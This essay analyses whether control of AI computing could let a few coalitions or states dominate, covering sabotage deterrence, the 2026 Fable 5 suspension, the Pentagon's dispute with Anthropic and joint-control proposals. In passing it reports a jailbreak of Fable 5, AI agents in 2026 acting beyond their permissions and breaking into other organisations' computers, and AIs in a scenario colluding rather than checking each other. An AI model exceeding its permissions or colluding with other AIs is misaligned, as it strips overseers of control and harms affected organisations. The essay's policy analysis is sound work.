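The second version assumes that ruling the whole world is three times as good as having a third of it. If a leader thinks it is only 1.5 times as good, a bid becomes attractive only when its chance of success exceeds 67%. The model also leaves out the possibility that another member will bid first. If each of the three members sees a 50% chance of losing everything to another member's bid, waiting is worth half as much. With the original three-times assumption, the chance of success needed to make a bid attractive then falls from 33% to about 17%. Distrust could therefore break up an agreement that all three would have preferred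 to keep.

Winning might also be bad for the winner. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, or pause. In the model, winning can do a state more harm than good, as it might if the state lost control of its AI. A selfish state could then have good reason to pause.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It starts with a nuclear standoff in which a first strike succeeds with probability *π* and otherwise leads to a disaster costing *D*. If striking also has a fixed cost *I*, the prize has to be worth at least

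*V\* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π*

With *π* at 0.5 and *I* at 1, raising *D* from 100 to 1,000 raises the necessary prize from 102 to 1,002. Fear of a worse war makes both sides more cautious. In the paper's model of the AI race, though, a state doesn't make a catastrophe less likely by waiting, because its rival may cause one anyway. *D* then counts equally against acting and waiting, so it doesn't affect the choice. This result assumes that one side's restraint has no effect on the other's. An agreement with reliable inspections could change that.

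It may also be impossible for any bid to win everything. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that if advanced AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race won't "rule the world". In that case *p* is close to zero, and the ordinary cartel model fits better.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states sabotage any AI project that threatens to give a rival dominance. A state would start with covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, and could move on to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. If everyone expects this, nobody should find a bid for dominance worth trying.

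The proposal is partly a prediction, since Hendrycks and his co-authors think states are already able and motivated to do this because leading AI projects need huge data centres that are hard to hide or protect. They also recommend inspections and clearer warnings about what would provoke an attack, to make the arrangement more stable. One of Hendrycks's examples of such a provocation is thousands of AIs doing AI research without people.

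*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, lists seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work and finds all of them missing or doubtful for AI. For example, a nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a state may never know when its rival has gone too far. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the mutual sabotage proposal acknowledges.

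Sabotage would also probably delay the project rather than stop it, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, likely affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China commonly sabotage each other's AI projects, and both countries continue more slowly.

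Michael Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Relying on such threats could still be dangerous, and Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became hard to sabotage in quieter ways, only the threat of missiles would remain.

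Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that many critics wrongly judge the proposal by the standards of nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, so a state has to know who attacked it and be able to strike back, whereas sabotage requires neither because it aims to stop a project before it succeeds. They add that vague warnings can also deter, since nobody has tested exactly how bad a cyberattack on America would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. They also say that in most projections automated research takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

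This is a stronger reply to the comparison with nuclear weapons than to MIRI's point about delay. Delay could still prevent dominance in a close race, because dominance depends on the gap between rivals. If China is six months behind and sabotage delays the American project by six months, China catches up. The same delay would matter much less against a lead of several years.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect superintelligence in American hands to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The inputs are rough personal judgements. Delaney also notes that Russia might have even more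 reason to attack because it can't otherwise compete.

### Deterrence can protect a cartel

Successful deterrence may save people outside the coalitions from a single ruler, but it also removes a reason for the coalitions to turn on one another. Suppose three coalitions share control of computing equally, and one that cheats has a 40% chance of winning everything. Each is better off cheating. If the threat of sabotage cuts that chance to 20%, all three do better by continuing to share.

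The United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other for decades while cooperating to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They led the drafting of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five states keep their nuclear weapons. Many countries without them benefited, since their neighbours didn't get them either. *Superintelligence Strategy* likewise combines deterrence with nonproliferation, including limits on the spread of advanced chips. These controls are meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, but they could also keep whole countries dependent on the coalitions.

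Mazarr would replace threats of sabotage with promises not to attack and with computing that is dispersed and better protected. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour making AI infrastructure more resilient. This should make war less tempting, but it would also make it harder to stop a coalition that really was about to dominate the others. Mazarr thinks such dominance is unlikely because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one side can impose its will.

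### A larger share doesn't always bring more power

Suppose three coalitions have 45%, 35% and 20% of the world's AI compute and make joint decisions by majority, with votes in proportion to their shares. Even the two smallest have 55% together, so any two can outvote the third, and the smallest is as useful a partner as the largest. But if the largest grows from 45% to 51%, it can decide everything alone.

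A small share can also bring no power. When the European Economic Community began in 1958, France, Germany and Italy each had four votes in its council, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. Many decisions needed 12 of the 17 votes. Every country except Luxembourg had an even number of votes, so any group of them that fell short of 12 had at most 10, and Luxembourg's single vote couldn't bring the total to 12.

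If votes were weighted by today's shares of AI compute, all other countries together couldn't outvote the United States, which has about 72% of the world's total. Among companies, Google has 25% and would need the support of others, such as Microsoft and Amazon, which would bring the total to about 54%.

The coalitions might never vote on anything. In a research race, the coalition with 45% of the computing could run more than twice as many experiments as the one with 20%. The two smaller coalitions could match it only by pooling their machines and results, and each would have to trust the other not to use them in its own bid for control.

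### Disagreements inside a coalition

Delaney treats the United States as a single actor for simplicity, but he acknowledges that private companies make many of its important decisions about AI. A president could promise China that the United States would slow down and then find that American companies had kept going. MIRI suggests that a government might also let the companies continue because it fears stepping in would ruin its chance of winning.

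Staff can restrain a company that needs them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and he was back within five days. The board had the authority to dismiss him, but it couldn't run the company without its staff. AI that replaced researchers would weaken this kind of pressure.

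Allies have their own interests too. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its most advanced lithography machines to China since 2019. China still accounted for more than a third of ASML's 2024 sales, mostly of older equipment, so each further restriction costs a Dutch company money. An ally might also object to the American project itself. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a state fully automated its AI research, even its allies would have good reason to be gravely concerned, because they would share the danger if the state lost control.

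Such disagreements can protect outsiders by making a coalition harder to direct. They can also break the agreements that keep coalitions from fighting, since a coalition's rivals may not believe a promise that some of its members oppose.

### How separate are today's companies?

The leading American AI developers compete with each other but depend on many of the same companies. By the end of 2025 their ties included the following:

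| Company | Ties to OpenAI | Ties to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Owned about 27% and rented it computing | Agreed to invest up to $5 billion and to rent it computing |
| Amazon | Signed a $38 billion computing deal | Had invested $8 billion and rented it computing |
| Google | Rented it computing | Owned a minority stake, rented it computing and supplied chips |
| Nvidia | Planned to invest up to $100 billion and supplied chips | Agreed to invest up to $10 billion and supplied chips |

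These investments weaken the incentive to compete, but not by much on their own. If Microsoft launched a product that took $100 of profit from OpenAI, it would lose about $27 through its 27% stake in OpenAI and still gain about $73. The loss of rent would reduce the gain further. A cloud provider can also profit whichever developer wins, which gives it less reason to back one against the others.

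There is plenty of evidence that AI companies are rivals. OpenAI's president and Anthropic fund opposing political groups. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its models. These conflicts show that the companies don't act as one, but the Windsurf case also shows that a supplier may refuse a customer to hurt a competitor.

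These companies look like competitors with business ties to one another, and there is no sign that they jointly decide how their computing is used. They would have to set up much less to start doing so than unconnected companies would, because they already have contracts, shared investors and one government with authority over them all. Chinese developers have far fewer such ties to American companies. If a crisis pushed each government to take charge of its own industry, today's nine or ten most important companies might become two coalitions.

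Two members could hold an ordinary cartel together more easily than ten, but the United States and China would be very unequal members. In the winner-takes-all version, a member is tempted to cheat whenever its chance of winning exceeds its share of the benefits. If the two countries split the benefits in proportion to their present shares of AI compute, 72% and 10%, China would get about 12%. Even a 15% chance of winning everything would then be worth more to China than the agreement. To keep China in the agreement, the United States might have to offer it a share of the benefits much larger than its share of the compute.

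### Millions of copies of a few minds

There may be fewer independent decision-makers than companies. In his September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo says that returns to scale will probably leave one to five companies, each running a million copies of one to three of its smartest AIs. That makes at most fifteen different AIs, and he speaks of about ten "minds" that would decide almost everything if they were superintelligent.

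The million human officials in a ministry have many different loyalties, and some may refuse an order or tell a journalist, whereas a million copies of one AI might all obey or all refuse. If training had given the model a hidden flaw, every copy would probably have it.

Copies of an AI can behave differently, though. Two copies with different instructions can argue opposite sides of a case, and they can learn different things at work. Kokotajlo's argument depends on their underlying values staying the same. AIs from different companies might also check each other, unless they made a deal, as the AIs do in the AI Futures Project's 2026 story.

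Kokotajlo points out that nobody can yet reliably choose an AI's values. If developers learned how, he thinks between one and a hundred people might choose the values that reshape the world. He would like a democratic process, such as a vote open to everyone, to decide those values instead. He considers this more realistic than spreading AI development across millions of small owners. Voters would still need a way to check that the companies had trained the AIs to have the chosen values.

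## What could keep control of computing from becoming control over people?

The most obvious obstacle to rule by computing companies is government. Nobody can hide a large data centre or move it abroad, and it needs land, electricity, permits and imported chips, so officials can stop it in many ways. In 2026 Texas, home of the Abilene campus, paused grid approvals for data centres. Such a pause delays only new machines, but Texas also has some power over those already running. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, requires very large electricity users that connect from 2026 onwards to let the grid cut them off in an emergency. Companies can avoid part of this by building gas plants beside their data centres or by choosing another state, though they then need other permits.

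### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government took a finished AI model off the market. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public and planned to offer Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected companies. On 12 June it received a letter about both models. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

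Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model, even those inside the United States, including its own staff. Tech Policy Press explains that the company couldn't reliably screen users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

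The two sides disagree about the reason. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws.

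According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that issued the order, told Congress in July that the government based it on its own evaluation of the risks. He declined to confirm or deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the order, but he said it "wasn't based on a phone call". Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and one of the companies that rent computers to it. If the newspaper was right, Amazon may have helped the government act against one of its own customers.

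The restrictions on Fable ended on 30 June. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. But the government's new scheme for reviewing models was supposed to be voluntary.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products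 and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

In August a federal judge in California set aside one designation because the law behind it covers sabotage by an adversary, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld another under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that, whatever its motives, Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government may now be able to use this power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

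In both cases the government could stop people from using a product, but it couldn't make Anthropic supply the product the government wanted. Anthropic still had its two restrictions in place at the time of the September ruling.

Taking over a company's machines might be harder still. In September 2025 the Dutch government gave itself the power to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packages most of its chips, and European carmakers began to run short of parts. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. A government that seized a data centre would get the building and the chips, but would still need replacement parts, software updates and people who knew how to run it.

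### What if the state takes over?

A state strong enough to commandeer its companies' computing could itself become the danger. Very few officials may be able to make such decisions on their own. Kessler said the Fable letter hadn't required sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat at the hearing, complained that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

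The judge in California, Rita Lin, found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government. The quotation is from *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a news report reposted by Formosa Deportiva.

Americans had some protection, since courts heard Anthropic's complaints and Kessler had to answer questions in Congress. People in other countries had much less. The Fable order targeted them and cut them off within hours. They could still use Anthropic's older models or its competitors' models, so most probably lost little. The same order would do far more damage if one company supplied all the good models.

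A government can also become too dependent on a company to punish it. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic partly because it had given contracts of similar size to Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025, but it still allowed itself six months to remove Claude. The Commerce Department reportedly let certain companies and government bodies use Mythos 5 again before it lifted its restrictions on Fable.

The legal scholar Cohen, in *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025), suggests that companies and states may not be opponents. Cohen defines oligarchy as extreme wealth that its owners use to gain and protect lasting personal advantage. In this account, the men who dominate the largest technology companies get their power partly from company law and partly from running services that people can't avoid, and ordinary economic regulation has little effect on these men.

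A founder can keep control of a company by holding special shares with extra votes. Suppose he owns 14% of the shares, and each of his has ten votes while everyone else's have one. For every 100 shares, he has 140 votes and the others have 86, so he controls 62% of the vote. Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta is roughly like this.

Cohen argues that these oligarchs talk about limiting the state but need it to stay strong and rich because their wealth depends on it. They try to rebuild parts of it, such as finance and public administration, in ways that suit them. Cohen's examples include the Department of Government Efficiency, which Elon Musk led in 2025. If this is right, it matters less whether the state or the companies have more power, because the same few people could influence both.

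The events of 2026 only partly fit this account. The government overruled a very valuable company within hours, though it used national-security law instead of the economic regulation that Cohen considers ineffective. The account also fits some owners of computing better than others. Microsoft, for example, is the second-largest owner of AI compute and has no controlling shareholder.

### Few developers, many users

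Even if a few companies develop all the best AI, millions of people may decide what it does. Barnett (2024) makes this point in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, a response to the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo preferred to ask whether advanced AI would emerge within one organisation or across many. Barnett thinks this leaves unclear which of three things is concentrated:

- developing the leading models
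- running the models and selling access to them
- deciding which tasks they do

A few developers could license their models to thousands of hosts, or a few hosts could let customers choose their own tasks and adapt the models. In 2024, Barnett thought that development was becoming concentrated and that hosting probably was too, but that users still had a lot of control over tasks. He therefore considered it less likely that all powerful AIs would unite behind a single goal.

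A commenter objected that anyone who controls development or hosting can cut users off. Barnett replied that hosts need their customers. Amazon has the final say over its servers, but it can't use them all itself and needs the rent. Contracts and laws could give users further protection, as they do for people with bank accounts. But he conceded that the government might turn out to have been in control all along, since it could nationalise AI by law.

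The Fable suspension showed the weakness of this protection. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in serving what it described as hundreds of millions of people, but it still cut them off because the government did not share that interest.

A host could also stop depending on its customers. Suppose they pay $50 million a year for each megawatt of computing. The host will probably keep serving them as long as it can't earn more by using the machines itself. If its own AI could make $80 million a year per megawatt by trading shares or designing drugs, the host would give up $30 million a year on each megawatt it rented out.

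Customers can also use a model only for tasks its developer allows. Anthropic says many users complained that Fable's safeguards, which cover cybersecurity among other subjects, were too broad. The company also decided to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. There are good reasons for both measures, but together they let one company restrict and monitor a very large number of people. Customers who can run an open-weight model on their own machines avoid both.

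### Will institutions adopt AI slowly?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will transform society as quickly as many scenarios assume. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Methods can improve within months, but organisations need much longer to change their rules, training and habits.

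Narayanan and Kapoor's main comparison is with electricity. Factories gained little when they just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings and working methods, which took decades. They also cite an August 2024 survey which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that its use amounted to only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

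If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, hospitals, courts and ministries will keep their own staff and procedures for a long time, and a threat to cut off their AI will be less frightening. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. A company with brilliant AI would still need permission to use it in a hospital or an army. They oppose policies that would restrict powerful AI to a few trusted companies, because such policies would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

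In November 2025 they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with members of the AI Futures Project. The two groups agreed that AI would no longer be a normal technology if developers soon built and deployed AI that could do almost everything people can. They also agreed that a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research would be bad and that governments should watch for one. Much of their remaining disagreement is therefore about how likely such AI is in the near future.

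Slow adoption by institutions such as hospitals doesn't restrict what a developer does with AI internally, including using it to design better AI. Some powerful institutions also adopt AI quickly. The Pentagon was using Claude on classified networks within three years of the first Claude model's release.

Gradual adoption can also end in dependence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains that people who delegate work to AI haven't necessarily lost power. They may still have the right to decide, a replacement for the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

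The Pentagon had all three of these in its dispute with Anthropic. A small town that let an AI system do its accounts might not have all three. The council could have the legal right to cancel the contract, but if it and every other town had dismissed their accountants years earlier, it might find nobody to take over the work.

### Can the owners direct the AI?

A coalition might own the machines and still be unable to make the AI on them do what it wants. The Pentagon had a version of this problem with Claude, which was running on classified government networks but which Anthropic had trained to refuse some tasks the military wanted to be free to assign.

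An AI model that refuses to help with mass surveillance could protect the public, much as a soldier does by refusing to fire on a crowd. But since a model's behaviour depends mainly on who trains it, this protection gives power to developers, who may be an even smaller group than the owners of the computers. The appeals court's ruling also gives developers a reason to drop such restrictions if they want military contracts.

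Developers don't fully control their AI either. In 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, acted outside their permissions at leading AI companies. Some broke into other organisations' computers. The companies could still stop the agents once they noticed, so these incidents fall far short of an AI takeover. But they suggest that a coalition couldn't count on millions of agents to do only what it told them.

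Unreliable AI makes a coalition's plan to take control less likely to succeed, but a failed plan could still do great harm. People outside the coalition would have even less control over the AI agents than the coalition did.

### What do experts expect?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, conducted between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the whole group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

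One of the risks was "power centralization", which the study defines as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups, leading to an unfair distribution of benefits and more inequality. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, and 80 claimed expertise in this one.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause by 2030. The highest level, catastrophic, included more than a million deaths, financial losses of more than $100 billion, and "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". The experts did this twice, first assuming that nobody would take additional measures against AI risks, and then assuming that governments and organisations would make cost-effective efforts.

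| Risk | Average probability of catastrophe, no additional measures | With cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing to develop AI) | 16.6% | 7% |

The measures reduce the estimate for power centralisation by about 39%, compared with 58% for competitive dynamics. One expert explained that such measures target safety rather than competition, and that antitrust cases move slowly. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

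The average of 18% has a 95% confidence interval from 12.1% to 24.8%. The interval shows how precisely the study measured the average, but individual answers could vary much more. The average would be about 18% if all 80 experts said about 18%, or if 16 said 70% and the other 64 said 5%.

The width of the interval suggests something closer to the second case. If all 80 answered, it implies a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of about 29 points, compared with 26 in the second case and close to zero in the first. So a minority probably considers catastrophe quite likely, while most consider it improbable. Saeri and colleagues also report that the experts disagreed most about the probability of extreme outcomes, and they name power centralisation among the risks with little historical evidence to guide an estimate.

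Losses of $100 billion would count as catastrophic even if nobody lost any political freedom, so the 18% is not an estimate of the chance that a few coalitions will rule through computing. The experts had very different harms in mind. One wrote about large companies using their control of compute to squeeze out start-ups, whose investors would lose their money. Another pointed out that ten companies, mostly in AI, made up 38% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

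The estimates may also be too high. The participants specialise in AI risk, and some volunteered for the study. Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The panel was also mostly Western, with 79% from Europe or North America.

The experts gave AI developers and governments the main responsibility for dealing with most of the risks. They gave comparatively little to infrastructure providers, the companies that supply computing and data, and rated these companies the least vulnerable to harm. At least one expert thought they deserved more of the responsibility. This expert's start-up had struggled to rent GPUs, reportedly because the main cloud providers favoured their large existing customers.

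## Should computing be pooled under public control or spread out?

Governments could try to stop a few coalitions from ruling through computing either by putting the machines under joint public control or by helping many more countries and people get their own. Joint control is possible because large numbers of AI chips are hard to hide, easy to count and easy to withhold, and because only a few companies can make them.

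In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues describe what regulators could do with these advantages. They could keep an international register of chips, require several parties to approve a large training run, or limit how many chips can physically connect to one another. The same controls could threaten people's privacy, leak commercial and military secrets, and centralise power, so the paper proposes five limits on them:

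- Leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone.
- Use technology that protects privacy.
- Control computing only for risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs.
- Regularly reconsider which chips need controls.
- Give people legal safeguards, including fair procedures.

A government that wanted to abuse its control could ignore all five. Licences for using large amounts of computing might also protect established AI companies from new competitors. Sastry and four co-authors worked at OpenAI, so they had reason to consider this objection.

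### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario from July 2026 in which the United States and China jointly control AI computing. Its subtitle is "Plan A", and the group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the two governments delay it until 2040. Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote some of the scenario, describes the deal as follows:

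1. Chip factories may sell only to licensed customers, and both governments send inspectors.
2. The governments trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres. The forecasters estimate that this would find 98.5% of the chips.
3. The governments move these chips to licensed data centres, where each side can inspect the other's machines and monitor what they compute.
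4. The governments set a ceiling on how capable AI can be and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts.

The plan pools control over machines but tries to spread the ability to build AI. Each government regulates its own companies, which must publish their research so that others can catch up. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the forecasters expect that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. Other countries would get access to AI, some data centres and a share of the income, but very little say. Astral Codex Ten calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and says the deal could work without them.

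In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explains how the two governments would enforce the deal. New chips would work only while they kept receiving a code from the rival country. The United States might also build its new data centres in Mongolia and China its own in Canada, so that either could seize the other's with less risk of a world war. If the deal collapsed, destroying the new machines would return both countries to roughly the computing power they had before.

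Inspectors would have to check what known data centres were doing and look for hidden ones. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that checking AI work in data centres could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. They would need to install monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides trusted to check confidential records without revealing them. Kokotajlo's group thinks the equipment would add 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre, or about $31–312 million for the Abilene campus.

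Hidden data centres are the harder problem. In one branch of the scenario, China runs a secret project with the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s beneath a hydroelectric power station. The world has about 200 million H100 equivalents by then, half of them doing AI research, so the secret project has 0.5% as much compute as the open ones. Kokotajlo argues that if a project that small could reach superintelligence in two years, the open projects could do it in months. Anyone who worries about small secret projects should therefore worry even more about having no deal.

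This argument works only if inspectors find nearly all the chips. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China differ by more than 6% of the world's total at the end of 2025, over four times the 1.5% that inspectors are expected to miss under the plan. Inspectors inside China could learn much more than outside analysts, but they would start with a poor count.

A secret project could also read the research that the open projects publish, which is partly why Plan A gets more of its progress from extra machines than from better methods. But a commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* says that most chips break after about five years of use. If so, a secret project that needed more than a decade would have to obtain replacements without anyone noticing.

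### Who would settle a dispute?

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* mainly objects that the deal gives two governments the means to watch and destroy each other's machines but doesn't say how they would decide what to allow. It suggests the plan might be "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. American regulators think this is dangerous, but Chinese regulators don't. The two countries' leaders bargain and threaten each other until they agree to ban this kind of AI.

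One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly accept a better procedure. He thinks openness and mutual threats would improve on the present situation even without a better procedure. But one may be hard to find, because two partners can't outvote each other and neither would want other countries to have the deciding vote.

A country might also destroy its rival's machines for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Suppose the American economy has a size of 100 and China's has a size of 70, and losing the machines would shrink America's by 20% and China's by 5%. America's economy would fall to 80 and China's to 66.5, so America's lead would narrow from 43% to 20%. A Chinese government that cared mainly about the gap might find this attractive.

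According to the 80,000 Hours interview, Tom Davidson of Forethought worries that destroying the machines might harm both countries so much that a government would let its rival cheat. Kokotajlo replies that the harm is deliberate, because governments should destroy the machines only to prevent something worse. He accepts that they might still misjudge a dangerous project and let it continue.

The plan's supporters call the deal "trustless" because each country could check the other's behaviour. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that both sides would still have to trust the initial count of chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the rules for judging evidence. He also thinks that putting valuable data centres where a rival can seize them would tempt governments to strike first during a false alarm.

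Publishing the research would reduce reliance on inspectors, because universities and competing companies could look for problems too. Someone would still have to check that the published records matched what the machines were doing. Friedman points out that publication would also give China access to American research, which Washington might refuse to share, but that a deal preserving America's lead would look to Beijing like a way of holding China down.

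The authors are not very confident about the politics either. Kokotajlo says they give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, while Friedman cites a range of 3–15%. Friedman also cites the project's estimate of a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years, which is about 6% a year at a constant rate.

### Who would watch the controllers?

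Plan A would let governments monitor much of what people do with AI. According to the critique, computers that definitely don't keep users' data could have a combined capacity of only 100,000 H100s. Computers with weaker privacy protection could add the equivalent of 100 million H100s, and those with none could add up to 100 billion. At those limits, about 99.9% of computing capacity would have no privacy protection. If people used AI for business, politics and private advice, the authorities could learn a great deal about them.

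The plan's defenders compare its controls with the rules for prescription drugs such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections, but most other people hardly notice the rules. The defenders add that governments can already make companies hand over many AI conversations, and that customers could choose between providers in several countries. The drug comparison fits the controls on buying chips fairly well, but people use AI, unlike Xanax, for political and confidential writing, such as campaign material and letters to lawyers.

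Another commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that any plan for joint control has a close variant that keeps the controls and drops the protections, and that whoever carries out the plan would prefer the variant. Astral Codex Ten concedes that a government might ban new open-weight models, as Plan A does from 2030, without making companies publish their methods. A co-author of the plan replied that several governments sharing power would still be much less dangerous than one dictator, particularly if some were democracies.

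Kokotajlo admits that openness wouldn't be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator. He suggests having the Supreme Court or a congressional committee supervise the president's decisions about AI, but he hasn't worked out the details. In the scenario, governments give AI systems control of nuclear weapons in about 2040, once they are very confident that the systems are safe. People still make ordinary policy, but if the systems turned out to be unsafe, people might have no way to take the weapons back.

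### A halt or an international authority

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (MIRI, 2025) proposes a stricter agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to keep them where inspectors could monitor them. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴.

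Sixteen H100s cost about $640,000 at Astral Codex Ten's figure of $40,000 each, so the inspections would reach small companies and university laboratories. MIRI would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. The coalition would therefore supervise research as well as machines, although people could keep using existing AI services. If AI stopped improving, owning many machines would give someone less power over everyone else, but the coalition's inspectors would gain power.

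Davidson would instead limit the number of machines while allowing AI methods to improve. Governments that abandoned the deal would then have to build new data centres before they could race at full speed. Kokotajlo considers this reasonable but points out that nobody can undo a discovery.

Stopping the growth of computing would also preserve today's inequality between countries, leaving those other than the United States and China with their present 18% of AI compute. If the world's stock instead doubled every year, the most Plan A allows, and these countries received 40% of the additions, their share would rise to 29% after one year, 34.5% after two and about 37% after three. A halt might make AI safer, but countries with few machines could then increase their share only by persuading others to give some up.

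Destroying the factories that make advanced chips would make a halt last longer. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement estimated that rebuilding the supply chain and training leading AI again would take 10–20 years. Kokotajlo replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that hidden chips would then matter more. A secret stock of 100,000 chips is tiny compared with 200 million, but it could be one of the largest left if the rest were dismantled.

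Another approach, multi-sovereign deterrence, would put most advanced AI computing under an international authority and give member states ways to resist it. The authority could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and building defences. Its leaders would serve fixed terms, and members would gradually regain control of computing to run approved AI. Countries that broke the rules would lose access to the best models, then to all advanced models and finally to ordinary AI computing.

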